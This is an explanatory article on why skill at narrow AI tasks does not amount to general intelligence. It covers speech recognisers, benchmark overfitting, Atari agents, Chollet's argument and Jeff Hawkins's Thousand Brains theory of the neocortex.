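# The generality problem in artificial intelligence: why skill at one task is not general intelligence

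## What narrow systems and general agents are

In artificial intelligence (AI), generality is a system's ability to learn and perform many different tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. For most of the field's history, AI systems lacked it. A program could beat the world chess champion but not play draughts, and a speech recogniser could transcribe a phone call but not answer a simple question about it. Since the 1950s, researchers have wondered how to get from such systems to machines that can handle whatever problems arise. Jeff Hawkins and Warren D. Smith have each described what that kind of intelligence would be, Hawkins arguing from the workings of the brain and Smith from the mathematics of computation.

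### How a learning system is built

Older AI programs followed instructions that people wrote by hand. Most current ones come from deep learning, in which a model finds patterns in examples and applies them to new data of a similar kind, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, explains. A speech recogniser is one example.

To build a speech recogniser, developers first collect many hours of recordings, each with a correct transcript. They then choose an objective, which is the number that training will push up or down. This could be the share of words the system gets wrong, but developers tend to use a smoother number, such as the probability the system gave to the correct transcript. The recogniser is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength called its weight. The weights start out more or less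 random, so the first transcripts are nonsense. After each batch of examples, an algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would make the objective better or worse, and moves the weight a little in the better direction.

Suppose a system multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, and the correct answer for an input of 2 is 6. With *w* = 2, the output is 4, which misses by 2, so the squared error is 4. With *w* = 2.5, the output is 5 and the squared error drops to 1. The algorithm keeps raising *w* until it reaches 3, where the error is zero. Training a real network adjusts a billion weights or far more at once. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, estimates that training a billion-weight model on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ arithmetic operations.

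A system can reach a low error on its training examples by storing them, so developers keep some cases back and test the system on those. For the speech recogniser, these are recordings not used in training. If it transcribes them well, it shows generalisation, which means doing well on new cases of a task seen in training. However, the held-out recordings usually come from the same collection as the others. If every speaker in that collection sat in a quiet office, a good score is weak evidence that the recogniser will work in a noisy kitchen.

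People do not always have to supply the correct answers for training. A language model can train by predicting a missing word in a sentence, and the original text contains that word. Developers can therefore train on enormous amounts of ordinary writing without paying anyone to label it.

### Tasks, agents and environments

A task is a kind of problem together with a way of scoring answers to it. Transcribing English phone calls, scored by the share of wrong words, is one task. Transcribing the same calls, scored only on names and telephone numbers, is another, and the best system for the first may not be the best for the second.

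A narrow system is one whose inputs, outputs, training data and objective people chose for one task. A speech recogniser, for example, takes in sound, gives out text, and has learned only from transcribed recordings. Training it with more computing does not make it less narrow. The European Commission decides which models legally count as "general-purpose" mainly by how much computing went into training, combined with an ability to produce language, or to produce images or video from text. Under its guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the threshold amount of computing. Nor are models that only play chess or only forecast the weather.

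A speech recogniser's output doesn't affect the audio it receives next. An agent repeatedly observes and acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses a wall, turns, and then faces a different part of the room. An agent's environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations and rewards from. For the vacuum cleaner, that is the flat.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which seems to include a thermostat. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition adds that the system acts "so as to affect what it senses in the future", and this feedback loop separates an agent from a recogniser. Lassiter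 and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that there is still no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own steps and its use of tools.

Russell and Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), also hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself. By that standard, the vacuum cleaner has very little autonomy, even though it works all day unsupervised.

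Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives rewards from its environment and learns to maximise the total over time. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned partly from human games and partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. An agent's choices determine which situations it learns from, a complication that does not arise in training the speech recogniser.

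Transfer is using what was learned on one task to do or learn another. An English speech recogniser shows transfer if its developers can adapt it to Dutch with fewer Dutch recordings than they would need to build one from scratch. Generality is the wider ability to handle varied tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Someone who joins a small office shows generality if, within a month, they learn the accounting software, calm an angry supplier and organise a move, none of which they were told to expect. A long list of skills is not quite enough for generality. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the ability to learn new skills as essential because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use.

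### Narrow or general, predicting or acting, weak or strong

How many tasks a system covers, how well it does them, and whether it acts are separate properties that people often confuse. Morris and colleagues rate breadth and performance separately. Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some threshold. Performance is how it compares, on a given task, with people who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and an "exceptional" system at least the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They also treat how much a system does without a human in charge as a separate question.

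AlphaGo is a narrow system that takes actions and plays Go very well. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). Morris and colleagues rate it "exceptional", whereas *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which uses a version of the same scale, calls it superhuman. Either label is defensible because Lee won one game. Nobody disputes that AlphaGo is narrow. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, which runs from 0 to 5, it gets a 1, the grade for a system that masters a single task and cannot carry its ability over even to closely related ones.

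A general method can, however, produce a narrow program. Later programs in the AlphaGo line needed far fewer human games and far less design specific to Go, and eventually did not need the rules in advance, but each training run still produced strategies for only one game. According to AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study, the methodology "was general, but the Go player was not."

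A learner can also be general and weak. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy's 1986 write-up of a 1971 lecture, describes an early attempt by R. M. Friedberg. Friedberg's system represented behaviour as a computer program, made random changes to that program, and tested the result. Any behaviour a computer is capable of corresponds to some program, so in principle the system could learn any of them. It learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy argued that the representation was general but the way of changing it was not. A small change in what a program does usually requires more than a small change in its text, so small random edits are a poor way to find slightly better behaviour.

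Some broad systems only answer. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, could look up facts, give advice, translate and write code, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 3 for generality. But it could act online or in the physical world only if a person carried out its suggestions. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding, but only about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at most other tasks. Answering and acting overlap somewhat, since an answer influences what the user types next.

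Whether a language model acts depends largely on the software around it. Developers wrap models in software called scaffolding, which gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. With such tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could carry out long sequences of actions without step-by-step supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists newer agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, and notes that they are increasingly common across industries. These systems are broad and can act, but that doesn't show how well they do on any particular task.

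Some writers use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, as a table of terms in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) does. This can mislead, because it makes AlphaGo a weak AI even though it beats champions at Go. It is clearer to use "weak" and "strong" only for performance on a given task.

The distinction between narrow and general is also unclear. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow and superhuman. The safety report counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact. Although these are different versions, the disagreement is mostly about how finely to divide up tasks, which is a problem for any attempt to measure generality.

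### From the General Problem Solver to AGI

In June 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon presented a program called the General Problem Solver at a conference in Paris, in a paper that *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed the next month. The program compared its current state with its goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and treated any obstacle to that operation as a new goal. Their example is a parent who has to get a child to nursery school: the difference is distance, a car reduces distance, the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop. They called the program general because this procedure was separate from any subject matter. It could work on symbolic logic or trigonometry once somebody supplied the objects and rules of the subject. McCarthy credited the program with that separation but thought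 it failed as a general problem solver, because most problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another, and most of the knowledge they require does not fit into rules of that form. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a draft of the lecture, McCarthy accepted that work on chess and theorem proving had been worthwhile, and asked for attention to a general AI able to tackle any problem a human can. Fifteen years later McCarthy found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever".

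By then the field had turned to single applications. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) describes cuts in American funding in the 1970s and the Lighthill report of 1973, which held that AI had largely failed to meet its "grandiose objectives" and called for a virtual halt to British research. The field recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that reasoned from the rules of one domain. They were useful but brittle. MYCIN, a medical example, had many rules for identifying the bacterium that was making a patient ill, but, as McCarthy pointed out, it could not express the fact that bacteria grow inside the body. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but attempts to turn Watson into a physician produced only assistants for routine tasks. Meanwhile, some theorists had returned to the older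 goal of general intelligence. Marcus Hutter published a mathematical theory of an optimal agent for all computable environments in 2005, and he and Shane Legg followed it with work on machine intelligence in 2007. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, became a common name for the goal, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. In 2021, AI100 still described all state-of-the-art applications as narrow, a description that does not fit the broad language models and agents of 2026.

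People know how to build a system that does very well at a task when they can choose its inputs, examples and objective beforehand. The generality problem is how to get from such systems to an agent that learns and acts well across many tasks, including ones nobody chose or foresaw.

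## Why skill at one task does not carry over to others

A narrow system relies on many choices that people make before it starts work. In speech recognition, for example, each step from sound to text depends on such choices.

### From sound to text to score

OpenAI released a speech recogniser called Whisper in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it processes a recording. Whisper first represents the sound wave as 16,000 numbers per second and cuts it into 30-second segments. It then measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, moving the window forward 10 milliseconds at a time. These measurements, called features, are easier to learn from than the sound wave, and they form a grid of 80 by 3,000 numbers for each segment.

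A neural network with two parts then turns the grid into a transcript. The encoder converts the grid into an internal representation of the speech. The decoder uses this representation to produce the transcript one piece at a time, where a piece is a short word or part of a longer one. Each new piece also depends on the pieces before it. In *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) describe older recognisers as a chain of three parts: a model of speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of the language. Engineers trained the parts separately, and errors in one stage spread to the next.

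Developers usually judge the transcript by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in the correct transcript, called the reference. S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted. Suppose the reference is "the parcel for Mrs Hall will arrive on Friday morning", which has ten words, and the output is "the parcel for Mrs Hull will not arrive Friday morning". The system has substituted "Hull" for "Hall", deleted "on" and inserted "not", so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The "not" reverses the meaning, but it counts as one error, just like the missing "on".

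The measure also counts harmless differences as errors, such as "Mister" where the reference has "Mr". Radford and colleagues wrote software to standardise spelling and formatting before scoring. On several datasets, this step cut Whisper's error rate by up to half without any change to the recogniser.

### What people fix in advance

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists what people contribute to current generative AI models, including the training data, the network design, the training task, and the measures of progress. The only contribution it lists for the machine is adjusting the weights. Roitblat is writing about language models, but the list fits a speech recogniser at least as well. The human choices that matter most here are the format of inputs and outputs, the objective, the data, and the point at which learning stops.

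The input and output format of Whisper, a speech recognition model, limits the tasks it can be given. Its decoder starts from a few markers that name the language, select either transcription or translation into English, and turn timestamps on or off. There is no marker for summarizing a call or listing the promises the caller made, and the model can't take a photograph of a handwritten letter as input. Developers could add a marker and retrain the model, but they would first have to think of the new task and find examples of it.

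Training a speech recognition model rewards matching the transcripts, which isn't quite the same as writing down what people said. Early versions of Whisper tended to add speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts included these names, so training encouraged the model to guess them, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model on transcripts without names.

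In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open speech recognition models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) made from recordings of the European Parliament. About 3% of the words in its reference transcripts involve a mistake. For instance, the transcripts tend to leave out an opening "Thank you, Mr President" that is plainly audible. The six models with the lowest error rates (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of these mistakes, while models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

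The top models could still transcribe those words. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, many of the models made far fewer of the benchmark's mistakes. For five models, adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of the original clip was enough to reduce the mistakes. Training had somehow tied the mistakes to the sound of the benchmark. Lebryk and colleagues don't know whether the cause was leaked test data, memorisation, or developers repeatedly picking whichever version scored best.

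LibriSpeech is a widely used collection of recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud. In 2015 a speech recogniser reached a word error rate of 5.3% on its clean test recordings, slightly better than the 5.8% reported for a human. By 2022 the best system had reached 1.4%. However, Radford and colleagues found that models trained on LibriSpeech still made roughly twice as many errors as a human on other datasets. They attribute this to the test measuring different abilities in people and machines. The human transcriber had not practised on LibriSpeech, whereas the machines had trained on a large amount of speech from the same collection.

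Speech recognition systems also have trouble with accents. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), every open model tested did much worse on Nepali speakers of English than it had on LibriSpeech, although differences in recording conditions may explain part of the gap. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites an audit of speakers born in 171 countries, in which error rates were highest for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

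More training can make a speech recogniser worse on data unlike what it was trained on. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned a version of Whisper, training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection of 997 hours of Turkish speech, over half of it from one set of podcasts. The fine-tuned model came first on a public Turkish leaderboard's test of media speech, with an error rate of 9.02% against 11.93% for the best unmodified model. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, the fine-tuned model's error rate was 12.82%, while the same unmodified model's was 11.35%.

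Outsiders cannot inspect that private set, so Gündüz relied on a different test, which another team built from 100 Turkish sentences under 20 sound conditions, including background noise and phone-style compression. The fine-tuned model had an average error rate of 13.49%, compared with 10.92% for the model it started from. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Gündüz had also built an in-house test to catch this sort of problem, but it drew on the same sources as the training data and wrongly ranked a later fine-tuned model above the unmodified ones.

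Fine-tuning does not always make a speech model worse on unfamiliar speech. With a broader mix of training speech and a larger starting model, a new version of one fine-tuned model performed as well as its unmodified base on an outside test. In a Kazakh experiment, fine-tuning made one type of network worse on unfamiliar speech and another type better.

OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper for about a million updates, or between two and three passes through the data, and then left the weights fixed. If a hospital starts to prescribe a new drug and such a recogniser gets the name wrong, it will be no better at it a year later, however often the staff correct the transcripts. Developers can restart training, but this may make the model worse at older skills. Gündüz cites a case in which training a Whisper model on 12 hours of Irish speech raised its error rate on LibriSpeech's English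 from 3.7% to 8.8%.

### Why a high score proves little about other tasks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned this pattern into a general argument. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, holds that developers can "buy" skill at a task. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can get a high score on a known task because its designers knew a lot about the task, or because it trained on a massive amount of data for it.
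2. Neither of these is available for a task that nobody foresaw.
3. So a high score on the known task is no evidence that the system could do the unforeseen one.

A program can become skilled through data alone. Suppose it has a table that lists a very large number of situations in a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and makes the move listed there. With enough entries, a program like this would play almost any video game well. Adding entries improves its play, but it still handles anything new by copying the nearest match.

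Chollet argues that chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a human because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that also work on many other things. Deep Blue's engineers supplied its method for searching through possible moves, and the intelligence involved was mostly theirs. Chollet is replying to the objection that critics of AI keep changing their standards, since chess counted as a sign of intelligence until a machine played it well.

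Game-playing programs strongly support the claim that extensive training can produce high scores without general ability. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a method that learned from the pixels on the screen and used the same network design and settings for seven Atari games. The method was general, but each game needed its own training run, and nothing learned in one run was available to the next. In the follow-up experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), each run used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames per second, and took about a week on one graphics processor. AlphaZero, the 2017 program in the AlphaGo line, also needed a separately trained network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

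OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

The premise that designers' knowledge and data run out when a task is unforeseen is less certain. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet, then tested it on standard datasets that it had not trained on. Whisper came close to human accuracy and robustness, which suggests that broad data can prepare a system for conditions nobody specifically planned for. The conditions in those tests were new, but the task was still transcribing speech. Language models trained on a large share of the internet's text are a stronger challenge to the premise, since most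 tasks people might think of resemble something in that text. The premise is therefore most plausible for data and knowledge that are specific to one task, and less plausible as they become broader.

Chollet's conclusion also needs care, because "no evidence" is a strong claim. Roitblat similarly argues on logical grounds that passing a test doesn't show whether the system used a method that works generally or only on that test. But a score can still change the odds. If 90% of general learners would reach a certain score but only 30% of systems tuned to the task would, that score triples the odds that the system is a general learner. If developers with enough money can get 90% of tuned systems to that score too, it doesn't change the odds.

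A high score on a famous test with a large budget behind it tends to be weak evidence of general ability. A high score on a task that was new to both the system and its developers would be much better evidence. In the results from Gündüz and from Lebryk and colleagues, the highest scores even went along with behaviour that was unhelpful elsewhere. A high scorer may still do well at other tasks, but someone has to test it on them to find out.

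### Trained players and easier games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tests Atari-playing agents on altered versions of the games they were trained on. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the altered version stops all the cars.

Agents trained to play Pong, a simple table tennis video game, came to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse, even though the ball was still in view. The agents had learned a shortcut, a pattern that works during training but isn't what the task really depends on. Shortcuts can be hard to spot. Here, tools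 that highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent had picked out the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent playing properly.

Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and an altered version. Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based agents did worse.

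That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. On a wider set of about 30 changes to 17 games, every type of agent still did worse than on the original games, although IMPALA's average stayed above expert human level. People's scores also fell on Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed, perhaps because they had learned safe routes through the old one or because they were tired.

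Building in more human knowledge helped only partly. Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Changing the colours made little difference to these agents, but most changes to how the game worked still caused large drops in performance. All of these agents learned a single game from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence about agents that start from a broadly trained language model.

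### Bundling narrow programs

A large enough bundle of programs, each able to master one task, might amount to general intelligence. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a small bundle of this kind, a program of about 960 lines of code. It searched each question for keywords, such as "next" and "sequence", to identify the type of question, and then applied a rule for that type. For a series of numbers, it checked whether they went up by a constant amount, multiplied by a constant factor, or followed another pattern common in IQ tests. For word puzzles, it tried every entry in a word list.

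The program's average score over 12 tests was 96.27, close to the human average of 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did best on tests that relied on mathematics and patterns rather than general knowledge or language.

Sanghi and Dowe helped their test-taking program by reformatting most of the questions by hand before entering them. When the program couldn't take in a question, such as one with pictures, they gave it the average mark for random guessing, which was a fifth of a point for a question with five options. They had not yet written routines for several common question types, including number grids, directions and finding the odd one out. They acknowledged that a small change in wording could make the program fail a question, and that it would fail a test made up of unusual questions.

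Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this program to show that IQ tests depend on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of special routines for common IQ questions. That is true of people, but a computer could be exactly such a collection, and it might get a respectable score while being "next to useless" at anything else. Legg and Hutter's own measure averages performance over a huge range of environments, so Deep Blue, which is similarly specialized, scores very low. This lesson was slow to spread: in 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer builders to have their machines take IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would do so soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, pointed out that this small program had done well on them eight years before his challenge.

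A much larger bundle would be more useful, and it might be enough for a fixed list of jobs. But it would still need a way to decide which routine fits a new request, and matching keywords is unreliable. Many tasks also require several skills in the right order. For example, finding out whether a voice message in Dutch changes a delivery date requires speech recognition, translation and a search of the order book. With 100 routines, there are 9,900 ways to run two different ones in sequence and 970,200 ways to run three. Designers can't check all of these in advance, and some tasks will need a routine that isn't in the bundle.

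Designers could give a bundle of routines a new component that works out which ones to combine and writes more when necessary. The result might be general, but its generality would come from the new component, not from the number of routines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe did the component's work themselves. They read through IQ tests, noticed which types of question kept coming up, and wrote a rule for each.

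## Hawkins's argument from the brain

Chollet's argument is about how developers get high scores. Jeff Hawkins reaches a similar conclusion by asking how one organ, the brain, learns to do so many things. Hawkins was a founder of the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring. He then set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and Numenta, a company that applies brain research to AI, in 2005. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, presents his theory of the brain, and *A Thousand Brains* (2021) extends it. The later book has a chapter called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". Together, the two books make this case:

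1. The neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with perception, language and reasoning, uses one learning method for all of them.
2. That method builds a model of the world through sensing and movement, and the model constantly predicts what will come next.
3. A system trained for one mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from pictures to labels, builds no such model.
4. So better scores at applications of this kind do not lead to general intelligence.

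In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins grants that expert systems and image-recognising networks have value, but sees a huge gap between them and human intelligence. He thinks the quickest way to close it is to find out how the brain produces intelligence.

### One circuit, many copies

The human neocortex is a sheet about the size of a dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick, and it takes up 70 to 75% of the brain's volume. Only mammals have a neocortex. The older parts of the brain include many distinct pieces with specific jobs, such as controlling heart rate, but the neocortex looks much the same everywhere. A mouse's neocortex also looks much like a person's.

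In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the neocortex works the same way everywhere. On this view, one area handles sight because it connects to the eyes, and another handles hearing because it connects to the ears. Mountcastle's basic unit was the cortical column, a cylinder of tissue 300 to 600 micrometres across, whose neurons all respond to the same small patch of skin or retina. Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 columns. Numenta's Subutai Ahmad, in the podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?* with Burger and Fusi, puts the number nearer 100,000, with perhaps 50,000 neurons in each. If every column runs the same circuit, working out what that circuit does would explain a good deal of vision, language and mathematics.

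*On Intelligence* proposes that the circuit remembers and predicts. Hawkins argues that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and retrieves them from partial cues, whereas a computer's memory returns whatever is stored at a given address. Someone who hears the first notes of a familiar song, for example, can hum the rest. The cortex also compares each new input with its prediction. Doug Burger of Microsoft Research recalls an example from the book about a basement staircase with one uneven step. The owner fixes the step, forgets, and nearly falls on the next trip down. By the fourth trip the new step feels normal, because the brain has updated its model of the staircase.

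Stored sequences work well for a song, since the notes always come in the same order, but less well for touch, since a finger can move across a cup in any direction and what it feels next depends on which way it moves. The theory in *A Thousand Brains* therefore adds reference frames, which are coordinate systems attached to objects. In a cup's reference frame, the handle has a fixed position relative to the rim, wherever the cup is. Hawkins compares a reference frame to an architect's computer model of a house, which can show the view from any spot, including spots where nobody has stood.

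*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025, revised August 2026) describes how a column might do this. Cells in one of its lower layers represent the sensor's location on the object. When the sensor moves, a movement signal updates that location, much as a person walking in the dark can keep track of their position by counting steps and turns. Cells in a middle layer pair the location with whatever the sensor detects there. The activity of cells in a higher layer stays stable while the sensor remains on the same object, so they represent the object itself. The column learns an object by storing these pairs of feature and location, and it can learn objects much larger than its own patch of skin or retina.

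Hawkins and colleagues base their location cells on grid cells, neurons in an older brain region that track where an animal is in a room. The mechanism is complicated, so they think evolution is more likely to have reused it than to have produced a second one.

Many columns usually receive input from the same object, so the brain holds many models of it. Long-range connections between columns let them settle on a single answer, which Hawkins calls voting. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he uses voting to explain why the world looks steady. The eyes move about three times a second, and each movement brings a completely new input, but a person looking at a water bottle sees one unmoving object because only the result of the vote reaches awareness.

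### Recognising a cup by touch

Suppose your eyes are closed and a column receives input from the tip of your right index finger. The column has already learned a mug, a bowl and a soup can.

The finger lands on a smooth, gently curved surface. All three objects have surfaces like that, so there are many candidates, each a combination of an object, a place on it and an orientation. Then the finger slides four centimetres to the left. For each candidate, the column can predict where on the object the finger should now be and what it should feel there. On a soup can it should feel more smooth wall, and the same is true of a mug unless the finger started just to the right of the handle. When the finger hits the handle, this rules out the can, the bowl and every mug candidate that predicted more wall. The column has now identified both the object and its orientation.

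The column also has to account for the mug's orientation. If the mug is lying on its side, a finger that moves four centimetres horizontally may be moving from the rim towards the base, so the column has to rotate the movement before adding it to the old location. Hawkins and colleagues propose that this rotation happens in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the neocortex. They suggest the same mechanism lets you read a line of text with your head tilted.

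Voting can greatly reduce how far a finger has to move. Suppose your left index finger rests on a curved rim, which could belong to the mug or the bowl, while your right index finger touches a thin curved bar, which could be the handle of a mug or a basket. Only the mug fits both. The distance between the fingers also has to fit. If the left finger were on one part of the mug's rim, the right finger would be on the handle, but for most other parts it would be in empty air. Voting therefore identifies both the mug and its orientation without either finger moving.

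The 2025 version of the theory is largely about combinations of objects, such as a mug with a logo on it. Hawkins and colleagues think that columns at every level of the cortex learn whole objects, whereas in the usual account of vision, early areas detect edges, later ones detect larger shapes, and only the last ones recognise whole objects. They also think that the connections between levels record which objects are parts of which others. One column represents the logo while another represents the mug, and they learn how the two match up one location at a time. Storing a single position, size and angle for the logo would not be enough, because people quickly learn a mug whose logo bends in the middle.

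### What a general machine would need

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins says an intelligent machine should learn continuously, learn through movement, have many models of each thing, and store knowledge in reference frames. He explains all four in the 2021 interview. People constantly update their model of the world, even with a fact as small as where a bottle of water came from. They learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Their knowledge of a coffee cup is stored in thousands of models, and reference frames let them imagine the cup from an angle they have never seen.

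Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He thinks that a more sophisticated model makes someone smarter, though not along a single scale. Two people can be equally clever and know about entirely different things. His criteria for intelligence concern how a system learns, so a system could not meet them just by having many skills. He allows that people can learn by reading a book, but treats movement as the basic way to learn.

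### How uniform is the neocortex?

If Mountcastle's idea is right, a piece of cortex connected to a different sense should learn to handle that sense. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT made such a connection in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway for sound. Many cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex normally do, and the ferrets could use this input to see. However, the map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, and the animals' vision was less sharp.

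People who are blind from birth provide similar evidence. Their visual cortex takes on other work, and researchers have seen it respond to Braille and spoken sentences. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita built a device that turned a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on the user's back. With practice, blind users could recognise objects, mainly when they controlled the camera themselves. This also supports Hawkins's emphasis on movement.

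These results show that a young cortex is very flexible, but they don't show that its areas normally use a single method. The visual cortex changes far less in people who lose their sight as adults, so by then the areas are no longer interchangeable. An area that can take on a new job might do it with several learning methods, all present throughout the cortex.

Critics can also point to specialised brain areas, though these are weaker evidence against Hawkins than they look. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) lists separate regions for faces, motion and colour, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) adds regions for places, speech sounds and music. But a single method can produce specialists when it receives different inputs, as DQN did with its Atari games. The second paper also reports that a modular organisation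 emerges in language models, although brain tissue faces pressures on its energy supply that a language model does not.

A harder objection is that evolution may have given each area knowledge as well as a method. *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2004), an AI researcher's response to *On Intelligence*, contrasts Hawkins with Eric Baum, who holds that human genes carry vast implicit knowledge about the physical and social world, and that software will need something similar. Such built-in knowledge is a prior, meaning what a learner assumes before it meets a task. Hawkins accepts some of this, and said in 2021 that people are not born as blank slates and that language is in some sense built in. The amount matters a lot for his programme because, if Baum is right, copying the column's circuit would give engineers a learner without the assumptions that make human learning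 fast.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs and octopuses open jars, though neither animal has a neocortex. They show that flexible behaviour doesn't require a neocortex, but they don't refute the claim that the neocortex uses one method. Bird brains may even support Hawkins's theory, since neuroscientists have found repeating, column-like wiring in the forebrains of pigeons and owls, which suggests that the arrangement may matter more than the particular tissue. Octopus brains evolved separately and are much harder to fit into the theory.

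Uniformity therefore looks plausible as a broad claim about mammals, but these experiments do not justify Hawkins's stronger statement in 2019 that the evidence is "overwhelming".

### Evidence for maps in every column

The claim that the cortex learns through movement has good general support. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1963 experiment in which kittens that did not control their own movement failed to develop normal vision. As far as anyone knows, every cortical column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement, even columns in visual areas.

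The more specific claim, that every column maps objects in a reference frame, is much less secure. Researchers have found activity like that of grid cells in several parts of the neocortex. Hawkins and colleagues single out a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which found that part of the human cortex encoded the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. They also cite a study in which people's brains used a grid-like code when they reasoned about a social hierarchy. That bears on the theory's boldest extension, that the brain also stores abstract ideas such as mathematics in reference frames. But Hawkins and colleagues accept that there is "no conclusive evidence" that all columns have object-centred reference frames, or that cells in the proposed layer produce them.

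The theory is hard to test, partly because researchers would have to record from many cells deep in the cortex while an awake animal explores a familiar object. Some findings would also support the theory if they were made but not refute it if they weren't. Hawkins and colleagues write that grid cells throughout the cortex would be strong support, but that their absence would not disprove the main claims, since some other mechanism could serve the same function. They also make predictions that are easier to disprove. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only at certain places on a known object. The theory predicts that if the object turns, the same cell will keep responding, even though the edge now falls at a different angle on the retina.

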